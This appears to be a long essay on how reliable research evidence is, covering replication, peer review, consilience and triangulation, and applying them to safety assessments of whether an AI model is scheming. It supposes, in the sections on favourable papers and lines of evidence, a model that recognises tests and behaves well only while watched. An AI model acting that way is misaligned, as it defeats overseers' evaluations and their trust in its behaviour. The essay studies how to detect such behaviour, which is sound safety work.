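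The newest large test comes from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Most of their studies were large enough that they would almost certainly detect an effect of the original size. They counted a replication as successful if it found a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original. By this standard, 49% of the papers replicated, and the median effect fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Success rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63% in education, but only 13 papers were in education, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The rate varied more with the definition of success, from 29% to 75% across 13 definitions, so whether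 a claim replicated is itself partly a fuzzy question.

Replication can't prove whether a finding is true. A true finding may fail to replicate because the second study differed in some way that mattered, and a false one may replicate because both studies used the same faulty questionnaire. Tyner and colleagues conclude that the problem to solve is overconfidence, since readers may treat published claims as more certain than they are. This seems right, and it applies directly to safety assessments. An assessment that drew on findings with a 50% chance of holding up could still be calibrated if its authors knew the rate and discounted the findings accordingly.

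These projects are good examples of self-correction, but they also show that it can be slow and poorly rewarded. The psychology results came out seven years after the original papers, and the SCORE results eight to seventeen years after. Brian Nosek, a psychologist on the 2015 project, told a press conference that volunteers had done the work for little individual credit, according to the British Psychological Society.

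Often nobody can check a result because the data are unavailable. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that in SCORE, data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. Where both data and code had been shared, 91% of results came out at least approximately the same when someone reran the analysis. Where researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources, only 38% did. An automated lab could do much better, because its agents can save every dataset, script and failed run. A developer can also assign agents to look for errors all day, since they have no careers to put at risk, but it would be harder to make their checks independent.

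### Many teams, one dataset

Rerunning an analysis won't show whether another reasonable analysis would have given a different answer. To find out, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same data and asked them whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. The data covered 2,053 players and 146,028 player-referee pairs. Each team had to decide, for instance, whether to adjust for a player's position or league and how to handle referees who give an unusual number of red cards. The teams used 21 combinations of control variables.

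The 29 teams reported their results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means the odds of a red card are twice as high for players with the darkest skin as for those with the lightest. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the spread, and the teams whose methods their peers rated highly also reached different answers. Someone who read only one of the reports would have had no good way to tell whether it was typical.

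A later study found a similar problem across many datasets. Aczel and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, took 100 published studies and had at least five analysts independently reanalyse one claim from each. Within a narrow margin, 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original. More of them, 74%, reached the same conclusion, while 24% found no effect or were inconclusive and 2% found the opposite. So the choice of analysis often changes the size of an effect, sometimes makes it disappear, and rarely reverses it. According to the Center for Open Science, the measures of credibility in SCORE were only weakly related, so passing one kind of check is poor evidence that a finding would pass another.

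These results support Pfau's claim that ordinary analysis is full of small judgements that affect the conclusion. They also suggest a cheap test, in which a lab could give one dataset to dozens of agents and compare their answers. Copies of one model might all choose the same control variables, so the lab would learn more by using models with different training, or by telling each agent to make the best case for a different set of choices.

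### Two committees, the same papers

Peer review is the usual way of judging research before anyone has repeated it. In 2014, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran the programme of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, and sent a random tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

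The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, when it had more than five times as many submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) found that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Accepting papers at random would have produced 35% disagreement. Again, about half of the accepted papers would have changed with a different committee. When the analysis allowed for decisions that the committees had marked as borderline, disagreement fell to 16%. The committees agreed least on which papers to choose for special presentation. One chose 29 and the other chose 25, and only 3 papers were on both lists.

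If each paper deserved one decision or the other, then for every paper the two committees disagreed on, one of them was wrong. On average, a committee was therefore wrong about at least 11.5% of all the papers, which is half the disagreement rate. The true error rate could be much higher, because both committees can make the same mistake.

Discussion among reviewers barely increased agreement between the two committees, whose average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 afterwards. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) found something similar at ICLR, another large machine learning conference. In 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after authors replied and reviewers talked. When the study simulated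 similar score changes without adding any information about the submissions, reviewers agreed more but the selection of accepted papers got worse. Real replies may contain information that improves the decision, but we can't tell from the scores how often this happened. Agreement after discussion is therefore weaker evidence of a good decision than it seems.

Cortes and Lawrence also estimated where the disagreement came from. They modelled each score as

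y = f + b + ε,

where f is the part of a paper's score that all reviewers would share, b is how generous the particular reviewer is, and ε is that reviewer's own opinion of the paper. The estimated variances were 1.28 for f, 0.24 for b and 1.27 for ε. Once they had corrected for generosity, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. Averaging more reviews reduces this part, but it does nothing about a mistake that all reviewers share, since the model counts shared mistakes as quality.

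Seven years later they counted the papers' citations. Among the accepted papers, review scores had no significant correlation with citations. Among the rejected papers that they could trace to other outlets, higher scores correlated with more citations. Citations are a flawed measure of merit, but these results suggest that the reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones. An automated alignment programme would need reviewers who could do both, because they would be choosing which lines of research to pursue.

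*APRES* (2026), which describes an AI system for evaluating and revising papers, reports that the system's decisions can be significantly more consistent than those of human committees. But part of that comparison came from running the same model twice, so it mainly shows that the model's decisions are repeatable. Cortes and Lawrence had already pointed out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. They also argued that if reviewers are going to make mistakes, it may be good for those mistakes to vary, so that no type of paper is always wrongly rejected. This is a strong argument against having one model review everything.

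### When to trust an expert's intuition

One response to this much disagreement among reviewers is to look for better experts. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, argues that skilled intuition is a form of recognition and needs two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, and the person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn them through practice and feedback. Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgement, while much of Klein's work was on professionals with excellent intuitions. They expected to disagree when they started writing together, but they agreed on most points.

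Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Interviewers eventually identified the cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. Stock pickers have years of practice, but stock prices already reflect most public information, so they have little left to learn to recognise. Experts who make long-range political forecasts have a similar problem. Philip Tetlock found them no more accurate than untrained newspaper readers.

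People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. An early twentieth-century physician believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which gave them the disease and seemed to confirm his predictions. Kahneman and Klein, following Robin Hogarth, call such environments "wicked".

Conceptual alignment research seems to meet neither condition on the questions that matter most. There may well be regularities in how very capable AI systems turn out, but nobody has seen enough of these systems to learn them, and each generation of models may change the cues. A researcher who has thought about deceptive AI for fifteen years has discussed it many times but seen very few outcomes. She does get quick reactions from her colleagues. These can teach her to avoid bad arguments, but they can also teach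 her what her colleagues find persuasive, and the two will feel much alike to her. Researchers in the field disagree widely about the basic risks, so they can't all have learned the right cues.

Kahneman and Klein think most professionals have "fractionated" expertise, meaning they are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Auditors may be good with figures such as unpaid invoices and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. An alignment researcher may likewise have reliable intuitions about whether an experiment has a bug, or whether a current model will exploit a certain test, because she has seen hundreds of cases and learned the answers. Her record on those questions is not a good reason to trust her views on superintelligence.

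Her confidence doesn't help much either. Kahneman and Klein note that confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, even when that information is redundant and flimsy. A long safety argument whose parts all support each other would tend to produce this kind of confidence.

AI agents could meet the practice condition more easily than people, since they can run more experiments in a week than a researcher does in a career. That practice should give them good judgement on questions that experiments can answer, but it won't supply feedback on questions where nobody has any.

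### Philosophy as the hardest case

Philosophers have worked with almost no outside feedback for more than two thousand years, so their record helps show what careful argument can do on its own. One of their main methods is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls named in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with judgements about particular cases and general principles that might explain them. Where the two conflict, she revises whichever seems less secure, and continues until they fit together.

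Suppose a philosopher believes that it is always right to do whatever saves the most lives. She considers a surgeon who could kill one healthy visitor and use the organs to save five patients. She has to change the principle if she is sure that the surgeon should not do this, or accept the killing if she finds the principle more convincing. In the "wide" version of reflective equilibrium, she also considers rival theories and any relevant findings from other fields.

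The method can produce surprises, because nobody knows in advance which cases will cause trouble for a principle. But most of the evidence consists of judgements about those cases. Two people who start with different judgements can each reach an equilibrium, and no measurement would settle which is better. A group with a shared prejudice could make its beliefs perfectly consistent and still keep the prejudice.

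David Chalmers argues in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015) that philosophers have not largely converged on the truth about the big questions, at least by the standard of the hard sciences. He reasons that they have not largely converged on any answers to these questions, so they can't have largely converged on the true ones. Individual philosophers may still know the answers.

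He supports the first step with the 2009 PhilPapers survey, which he ran with David Bourget. About 930 philosophers answered it. He and Bourget ran it again in 2020, with about 1,800 respondents, and the split persisted. The table gives the percentage who accepted or leaned towards each view.

| Question | Most common view | 2009 | 2020 | Main rival | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do people have free will? | Yes, and it is compatible with determinism | 59 | 59 | Yes, and it is incompatible with determinism | 14 | 19 |
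| Is the mind physical? | Yes | 57 | 52 | No | 27 | 32 |
| Are there objective moral facts? | Yes | 56 | 62 | No | 28 | 26 |

The 2020 survey covered a wider group, so the small changes from the earlier one mean little. The size of the split is more informative, because it limits how reliable philosophers can be. If only one answer can be right, at most about 59% of those surveyed in 2020 were right about free will. But about 80% accepted that there is an external world and that we can know about it.

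A common reply is that progress in philosophy takes other forms, and Chalmers accepts much of it. Philosophers have ruled out some positions, such as the view, once held by many of them, that knowledge is justified true belief. In 1963, Edmund Gettier described a man who has excellent evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. The man concludes that whoever gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. But the man himself gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His belief is true and justified, but few philosophers would call it knowledge, and most of them gave up the old definition. Philosophers have also drawn useful distinctions. Saul Kripke, for example, distinguished what could not have been otherwise from what we can know without observation.

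Philosophy's record also looks worse than it is because of a selection effect. Questions about motion and perception used to belong to philosophy, and they became part of physics and psychology once people found reliable ways to answer them. The questions that remain in philosophy are the ones that still lack such a method.

The reply is fair, and it is good news for part of alignment research. An AI that found a Gettier-style counterexample to a proposed definition of honesty would have done something useful, and people could check it by reading it. But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to establish whether it is safe enough, and refuting several bad arguments for its safety would not do that. Reviewers could understand the remaining arguments and still disagree about them, as philosophers do about free will, and the developer would have to decide by a certain date.

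### What volume does to review

Automated research would also give reviewers far more to read, as has already happened at machine learning conferences. ICLR reviewed 4,833 papers for its 2023 meeting and 40,458 for 2027. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the first round of reviews for 2027 took 188 working years. They fitted a model to the public ratings and simulated the conference, defining a paper's quality as whatever its reviewers' judgements have in common. In the simulation, a second set of reviewers would have accepted 56% of the papers that the first set accepted in 2023, and 47% in 2027. The chance that a paper in the top tenth by quality would be rejected rose from 13% to 25%.

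The spread among reviews of the same paper hardly changed up to 2025, so careless reviewing doesn't seem to be the main reason. But clearly high ratings became rarer, and more papers ended up close to the cutoff, where one slightly harsher reviewer can decide the outcome. The largest drop came in 2027. In the model, most of it comes from changes to the conference's review process, with fewer reviews per paper and four rating levels instead of six.

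The evidence on final decisions is less alarming. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates that two ICLR committees would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no robust trend. Arbuzov and colleagues also find no trend in the final ratings up to 2025. The decline they report is in the first-round ratings, before authors reply, and their 2027 figures come from a simulation of decisions the conference had not yet made.

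Arbuzov and colleagues calculate that giving each 2027 paper as many reviews as in 2026 would take another 50 working years and raise the share of accepted papers that belong on the list from 58.5% to 60.8%. They prefer to filter in stages. A program would check each paper's form and basic soundness, authors would rank short summaries of one another's papers, twenty readers would give quick judgements, and only the leading papers would get full reviews. They estimate that this would take 57% as much expert time as three full reviews of every paper. A developer could review its agents' work in a similar way, though a filter that relied on summaries would miss errors that appear only in the details.

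Other institutions have limited how much people can submit. ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for computational linguistics conferences, has capped authors at 20 submissions since October 2026 (*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, 2026). The best-known cap is at arXiv, a server where researchers post papers after screening by volunteer moderators but without full peer review. Its monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when they generated almost 9,000 support tickets (Boboris, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, 2026). From 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, as a stopgap while it decides what to expect of authors who use AI and improves its moderation tools.

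The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting. Avasthi (2026) objects that rejected papers count towards the limit, and that how much science enters the record now depends on how much time the moderators have. She has a point, but the moderators' time was always limited. Before AI, writing a paper took so much effort that most authors submitted far too few for this to matter.

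There is no sign yet that the author cap has slowed submissions. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports about 42,000 new papers in October, roughly 4% more than in September. Doubling in two years requires growth of about 3% a month. However, one month is very little data, and submissions might have risen faster without the cap.

A developer could enforce a limit on its own agents much more easily, because it decides how many reports they send to human reviewers. But sending fewer reports would not make the reviewers' judgement reliable. In the ICLR simulation for 2023, when there were fewer than 5,000 papers, about a third of the accepted papers should not have been accepted.

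## Consilience: agreement between independent lines of evidence

Better peer review would help people judge a single paper, but an overall safety assessment has to draw on many papers. Ten papers that support the same conclusion may make it nearly certain or may add hardly anything to the first, depending on whether the same mistake could have made them all wrong.

Consilience is agreement between lines of evidence that would go wrong for different reasons. William Whewell, an English philosopher and historian of science, introduced the term in 1840. He had noticed that a theory devised to explain one class of facts sometimes explains a quite different class without adjustment. For example, Thomas Young calculated the wavelength of light from the fringes around shadows and got nearly the same figure as he had from the colours of thin films. Whewell thought such agreement could not be accidental,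 and he knew of no case in which it had supported a hypothesis that later proved false.

Coko (2023), in *Hypothesis and Consilience in the Nineteenth Century*, points out that Whewell's two favourite examples, Newton's theory of gravitation and the wave theory of light, turned out not to be strictly true. John Stuart Mill objected at the time that some other hypothesis might explain the same facts equally well. So consilience doesn't give certainty, but it can be strong evidence for whatever the separate lines have in common. Young's two measurements supported the claim that light has a wavelength, which physicists still accept. They gave much less support to the aether, because his calculations didn't depend on what the waves travelled through.

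Whewell used "consilience" to mean that one theory explains several kinds of fact. The word now also means that separate studies support the same claim, which is the more useful sense for a safety assessment. Consilience in this sense differs from replication, which uses the same method again and can repeat its faults, and from consensus, which is agreement among people. If ten doctors believe in a treatment because they all read the same trial, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the trial itself.

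### Robustness and triangulation

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) applied a version of consilience to mathematical models, all of which simplify nature and are therefore partly false. If several models with different simplifications lead to a similar result, the result probably doesn't depend on the details of any one model. Levins called such a result robust, and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". As Harris notes, philosophers still disagree about whether robustness confirms a result. One reason for doubt is that models are not observations, so their agreement may only reflect assumptions their builders shared.

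Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, explains why it is valuable to have separate arguments for the same conclusion. If each step of an argument has an independent probability p of being wrong, a chain of m steps is sound with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. At p = 5%, a ten-step chain fails about 40% of the time, which makes it much less reliable than any single step. But if three such chains are independent, the chance that all of them fail is only about 6%.

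Epidemiologists call their version of consilience triangulation. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, define it as combining results from approaches whose main sources of bias are different and largely unrelated. They ask researchers to check that the approaches address the same causal question, allow for differences in the timing and length of exposure, and name each approach's main biases. They also ask researchers to state which way each bias would push the result, where possible, and preferably to include approaches with opposite biases. If one method tends to exaggerate an effect and another tends to understate it, bias is unlikely to explain why they agree.

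Suppose researchers want to know whether smoking during pregnancy makes babies lighter. Smokers tend to be poorer, so simply comparing them with non-smokers could be misleading. Researchers can compare siblings whose mother smoked during only one of the pregnancies, which removes stable differences between families. They can also look at fathers who smoke. If poverty explained the whole difference, a father's smoking should be associated with low birth weight about as strongly as a mother's.

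Lawlor and colleagues don't count applying several statistical methods to one dataset as triangulation, because faulty measurements and unmeasured differences between people would affect all the results. The 29 teams that analysed the red-card data could therefore check one another's statistics, but not the data. Different study designs may also share a fault. *Triangulation in biomedical research* gives the example of a data source that misclassifies outcomes, which biases every method that uses it.

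### Counting molecules

In 1900, some eminent scientists still doubted that atoms existed. If atoms exist, a fixed amount of a gas contains a definite number of molecules, and every sound way of counting them should give the same answer. Avogadro's number is the number of molecules in one mole, which for hydrogen gas is about 2 grams. In *Les Atomes* (1913), the French physicist Jean Perrin collected more than a dozen ways of estimating it. The results lay between about 6 × 10²³ and 7.5 × 10²³, and the modern value is 6.02 × 10²³.

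Perrin did some of the work himself, using microscopic grains of resin in water. Gravity pulls the grains down while collisions with molecules scatter them, so they thin out with height as air does above a mountain. He counted n₀ grains at one level and n at a level h higher, and calculated

N = RT ln(n₀/n) / (mgh),

where R is the gas constant, T the temperature, g the strength of gravity, and m the mass of a grain minus the mass of the water it displaces. He also tracked how far single grains wandered. Einstein had shown in 1905 that this gives

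N = RTt / (3πηa⟨x²⟩),

where ⟨x²⟩ is the average squared distance that grains move in one direction in time t, η is the viscosity of water, and a is the radius of a grain.

Both methods need the radius, so they are not fully independent. But the first also uses the mass, which depends on the radius cubed. If Perrin had overestimated the radius by 10%, the first method would have given a number 25% too low and the second only 9% too low, so the mistake would have shown up as a disagreement. Other methods used no grains. Physicists counted the alpha particles that radium emits and measured how much helium they became, and they also estimated the number from how air scatters blue light. It is hard to think of one mistake that would push all of these methods towards the same wrong answer. Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading chemist who had long opposed atomic theory, had already accepted it by 1909 because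 of evidence like this.

### Smoking and lung cancer

Researchers could not ethically assign people to smoke, so the case against cigarettes had to rest on several imperfect kinds of evidence. In early studies, they asked hospital patients about their past smoking. Patients with lung cancer might have remembered their smoking differently from other patients, so in later studies researchers recorded people's habits first and then tracked who died. In one group of 249,000 Americans, the death rate from lung cancer was about ten times as high among regular cigarette smokers as among non-smokers. *Lung Cancer and Tobacco Smoking in Norway* used patients with other types of lung tumour, which pathologists distinguished under the microscope, as a comparison group. If lung patients tended to exaggerate their smoking, both groups should have been affected, but the risks were of the same order as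 in earlier studies. Experimenters had also produced tumours in mice with tobacco tar.

The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might cause people both to smoke and to get lung cancer. This was a good objection, because such a gene would have biased all the human studies in the same direction. Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues answered it in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959, republished 2009) by calculating how common the gene would have to be to explain the link.

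Suppose that smoking is harmless, that a fraction p₁ of smokers and p₀ of non-smokers carry the gene, and that it multiplies the risk of lung cancer by k. Smokers will then get lung cancer at

(1 + (k − 1)p₁) / (1 + (k − 1)p₀)

times the rate of non-smokers. However large k is, this ratio can't exceed p₁/p₀. To explain a ninefold risk, the gene must therefore be at least nine times as common among smokers. Even that may be too little. If 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers carried a gene that multiplied the risk by 20, smokers would have only about 6 times the risk.

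*A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) applies the argument to a 1964 study that matched 36,975 smokers with similar non-smokers and found 9.17 times as many lung cancer deaths among the smokers. Allowing for chance, a gene would have to be about five times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the result. Geneticists have since found variants that affect both smoking and lung cancer, as Fisher predicted. But among people who smoke the same amount, carrying two copies of such a variant raises the odds of lung cancer by a factor of only about 1.7, which is far too little to explain the result.

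A large effect isn't always this convincing. Zhang and Small also describe a 1976 study in which cancer patients who took vitamin C survived for about 210 days, compared with 50 days for similar patients who did not. The researchers did not account for how advanced the cancers were, and doctors had apparently declared the vitamin C patients terminally ill much earlier. Randomised trials later found no benefit. The smoking researchers had done more to rule out alternative explanations. According to *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (2026), Cornfield and his co-authors also considered age, sex, diagnostic practices, city life and environmental exposure.

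### When many studies share a bias

By the 1990s, dozens of observational studies had found that women who took oestrogen after menopause had less heart disease, often by a third or more. The studies covered different groups of women, and oestrogen was known to improve cholesterol levels, which offered a plausible mechanism. Many doctors prescribed hormones partly to protect the heart. The Women's Health Initiative, an American research programme, then randomly assigned 16,608 women to take either oestrogen with progestin or a placebo. The investigators stopped the trial in 2002, after about five years, because the harms outweighed the benefits. Women on the hormones had about 29% more heart attacks and deaths from coronary disease.

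Women who chose to take hormones were typically already richer, better educated and healthier. Researchers adjusted for some of these differences but couldn't remove all of them. Because the bias ran in the same direction in most of the studies, pooling more of them made the estimate more precise without removing the bias. Bias may not be the whole explanation, though. Women in the observational studies usually started hormones around menopause, while the average age in the trial was 63. The two kinds of study may therefore have measured somewhat different effects, which is why Lawlor and colleagues ask researchers to compare the timing of exposure.

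Theoretical models can share a bias too. Wimsatt describes twelve models of group selection, in which evolution favours traits that help a whole group of animals. Nearly all implied that group selection would rarely matter. Michael Wade then tested it on flour beetles and found that it could overwhelm selection acting on individuals. When he went back to the models, he found five common assumptions, all unrealistic and unfavourable to group selection. Every model made at least three of these assumptions, and five models made all five. The models' agreement had looked more independent than it was because they came from a variety of biologists, some of them sympathetic to group selection.

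### Ten favourable papers

Bowkis and colleagues worry that the same thing could happen in a safety assessment. They imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new AI model is not scheming. But all ten might rely on the persona selection model, roughly the idea that a language model learns to play many characters and that further training selects one of them. If that idea doesn't predict the new model's behavior well, all ten papers could be misleading, even if each is correct given its assumptions.

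Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the developer starts with even odds that the model is scheming. If it is not scheming, every paper will come out favourable. If it is scheming, each paper has an independent one-half chance of coming out favourable anyway. The probability of ten favourable papers about a scheming model is then (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is scheming after ten favourable papers is

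(1/1,024) / (1 + 1/1,024) = 1/1,025,

or about 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a shared assumption is false, in which case all ten papers will be favourable whatever the model is like. The probability of ten favourable papers about a scheming model becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/1,024) ≈ 0.101,

and the probability of scheming becomes 0.101/1.101, or about 9%. A developer who treated the papers as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 90.

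| Favourable papers | Probability of scheming if the papers are independent | Probability with a 10% chance of a false shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 3 | 11% | 18% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9.1% |

More papers of this kind can't bring the figure below 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, because they provide no evidence about the assumption. One favourable paper that doesn't rely on the assumption, with the same one-half chance of being wrong about a scheming model, would reduce the figure from 9.2% to 4.8%. Ten papers that rely on a different assumption, with a separate 10% chance of being false, would reduce it to about 1%. So would research that cut the doubt about the original assumption from 10% to 1%. An automated lab could easily produce a thousand more papers of the original kind, which would make its assessment look much better supported but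 no safer to act on.

Real dependencies are harder to find than this one. Besides the agents' shared training, Bowkis and colleagues name human reviewers' shared biases and the research's common methods and concepts as sources of dependence. They add that a group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated. Suppose there are four equally likely possibilities: papers A, B and C are all wrong, only A is wrong, only B is wrong, or only C is wrong. Each paper is wrong half the time, and any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, as they would be if they were independent, so checking every pair would reveal nothing unusual. But all three are wrong a quarter of the time, and if the papers were independent, that would happen only an eighth of the time.

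The dependencies may also change from one model to the next. If a new model learned to influence its own training, the conclusions of every paper that set this possibility aside could stop holding at the same time.

### Whether variety always helps

Counterintuitively, varied evidence does not always confirm a claim more strongly than the same amount of similar evidence. In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed this with a model in which an instrument is either reliable or a randomiser, which gives positive results with a fixed probability whatever the truth is.

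In a simplified version, a reliable instrument is always right. Let r be the probability that an instrument is reliable, and let a be the probability that a randomiser gives a positive result. Two positive results from one instrument multiply the odds on the hypothesis by

1 + r/((1 − r)a²),

while one positive result from each of two separate instruments multiplies them by

(1 + r/((1 − r)a))².

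If r and a are both 0.2, then from even odds, two positive results from a single instrument raise the probability of the hypothesis to 88%, while one positive result from each of two instruments raises it to only 84%. A randomiser would rarely give two positive results in a row, so the second result is good evidence that the instrument works. When the results come from different instruments, each result is weaker evidence that the other instrument works.

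François Claveau replied in 2013 that unreliable sources are often biased in one direction. In his model of such sources, consulting a fully independent source was again better than consulting the same source twice, although a partial increase in independence could still reduce confirmation. Barbara Osimani and Jürgen Landes later allowed reliable instruments to make random errors and biased ones to respond somewhat to the truth. Varied evidence could still fail to help in their model, but in a smaller range of cases, and it helped in most realistic ones.

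The result is correct, but it probably matters little for safety tests. In the simplified version, the single instrument does better only if 1 − 2a exceeds r/(1 − r), which can't happen when a is one half or more. A faulty test for scheming will usually pass nearly every model, since its most likely fault is that it doesn't provoke the bad behaviour. With a = 0.9 and r still 0.2, two passes on one test raise the probability that the model is safe from 50% to 57%, while passes on two separate tests raise it to 62%. The result would matter more for a test that most models fail, because repeated passes on it would be informative.

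### Lines of evidence about an AI model

Alignment researchers already have several kinds of evidence that can go wrong in different ways.

| Line of evidence | What researchers do | Why it might wrongly favour a scheming model |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Put the model in situations that tempt it to misbehave | The model may recognise the test |
| Evidence from model internals | Look for internal activity associated with deception | The measured activity may track something else, such as stories about lying |
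| Training experiments | Give other models a known flaw on purpose, then see whether a method detects or removes it | An artificial flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by itself |

A model that recognised a test might behave well in it while its internal activity still revealed the deception. Agreement between the first two lines is therefore stronger evidence than agreement between two sets of behavioural tests. But the lines are less independent than the table suggests. Researchers often build a detector for internal activity from examples of honest and dishonest behaviour, which may come from artificial scenarios like those in the tests. They may also validate the detector on the deliberately flawed models. If their idea of what scheming looks like is wrong, all three lines could fail together, much as the group selection models did.

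Researchers could plan for this. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends choosing approaches that complement one another rather than collecting whatever studies exist. A lab could include tests with opposite biases. An auditing agent that pushes a model hard in contrived scenarios will probably overstate how often the model misbehaves, while a review of ordinary conversations will probably miss rare misbehaviour. If the audit still found very little, its bias couldn't explain the good result, unless the model had recognised the audit and behaved better because of it. The lab could also ask people who hadn't designed any of the tests to list the assumptions that all the lines of evidence share.

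### How often language models make the same mistakes

If AI agents do most of this research and check one another's work, the independence of the evidence depends partly on how similar their mistakes are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures this similarity by counting how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. With four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Errors were substantially more correlated when the models shared a developer or base architecture, and when both were individually accurate.

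Some of this is unsurprising, because one wrong answer may be much more plausible than the others. The pattern is still a problem for an automated lab, because the best models are the natural choice for both doing the research and reviewing it, and they may also be the most likely to make the same mistakes. A weaker model with different training would miss more errors overall, but it might catch some that the best models all miss.

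*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and removing questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data left it about the same. The paper gives typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. If forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have correlation ρ, averaging n of their forecasts is as good as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. By this formula, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding more similar models would never raise that above 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to 2.1, and a large crowd of them to nearly 5.

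These numbers probably exaggerate the difference. A surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so even forecasters with nothing in common would have somewhat correlated errors. The human figures also come from separate research, and much stronger models have replaced GPT-4o. Still, the numbers are decent evidence for Pfau's concern that a few similar models would lose the diversity that protects science. Forecasting differs from reviewing an experiment, so a lab should measure the overlap on its own work. Two reviewing models that each miss 20% of errors will together miss 4% if their misses are independent, and 20% if they miss the same errors.

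### Mapping the dependencies

Once a lab has some idea of which results depend on each other, it needs a way to combine them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing scalable oversight methods don't do this well, because most, including debate between AI systems, assume that the separate judgements are easy to combine. They suggest borrowing from engineers who write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system such as a railway signal is safe enough to use. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2020 that such cases use Bayesian belief networks.

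A belief network is a diagram in which each uncertain claim is a node and arrows run from each claim to those that depend on it. Each node has a table that gives its claim's probability for every combination of true and false among the claims that point to it. The calculation about the ten papers is a small belief network in which each paper has one arrow from "the model is scheming" and another from "the shared assumption is true". Anyone who draws the network has to write down the assumption and assign it a probability, and can then see how much the conclusion changes when that probability changes.

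This would be a clear improvement on a list of favourable results. But the 10% in the example is a judgement, and drawing a diagram doesn't make it more accurate. The tables also grow quickly, since a paper that depends on ten yes-or-no claims needs 1,024 probabilities unless someone simplifies the table. In 2017, NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments and found that the methods could give implausible results and that there was little evidence they worked in practice. The most serious limitation for alignment is that the network contains only the dependencies somebody has thought of.

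### Compressing a body of research

With fewer results to combine, people would have fewer dependencies to work out. A developer could ask an agent to pick the most important papers, but would then have to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues propose compactification, in which an agent periodically writes a few new research outputs designed to contain what the whole body of research has taught. A separate agent, which sees only these outputs, tries to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The predictions are scored for accuracy, and developers could train agents to improve that score.

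*Oversight of automated research via summarisation* reports a small test of a similar idea, using 48 invented languages in place of research. A strong model studied 100 translated phrases and wrote a short summary of the language's grammar. A weaker model, which had a glossary, then used the summary to translate new phrases. With the best summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker model got 43% of the phrases right, about the same as the 40% it managed with all 100 examples. The summaries were even more useful for checking translations. Qwen2.5-7B was too weak to translate with the summary, but could use it to tell right translations from wrong ones 64% of the time, compared with 51% without it. This is encouraging because human overseers would mostly be checking work they could not have produced.

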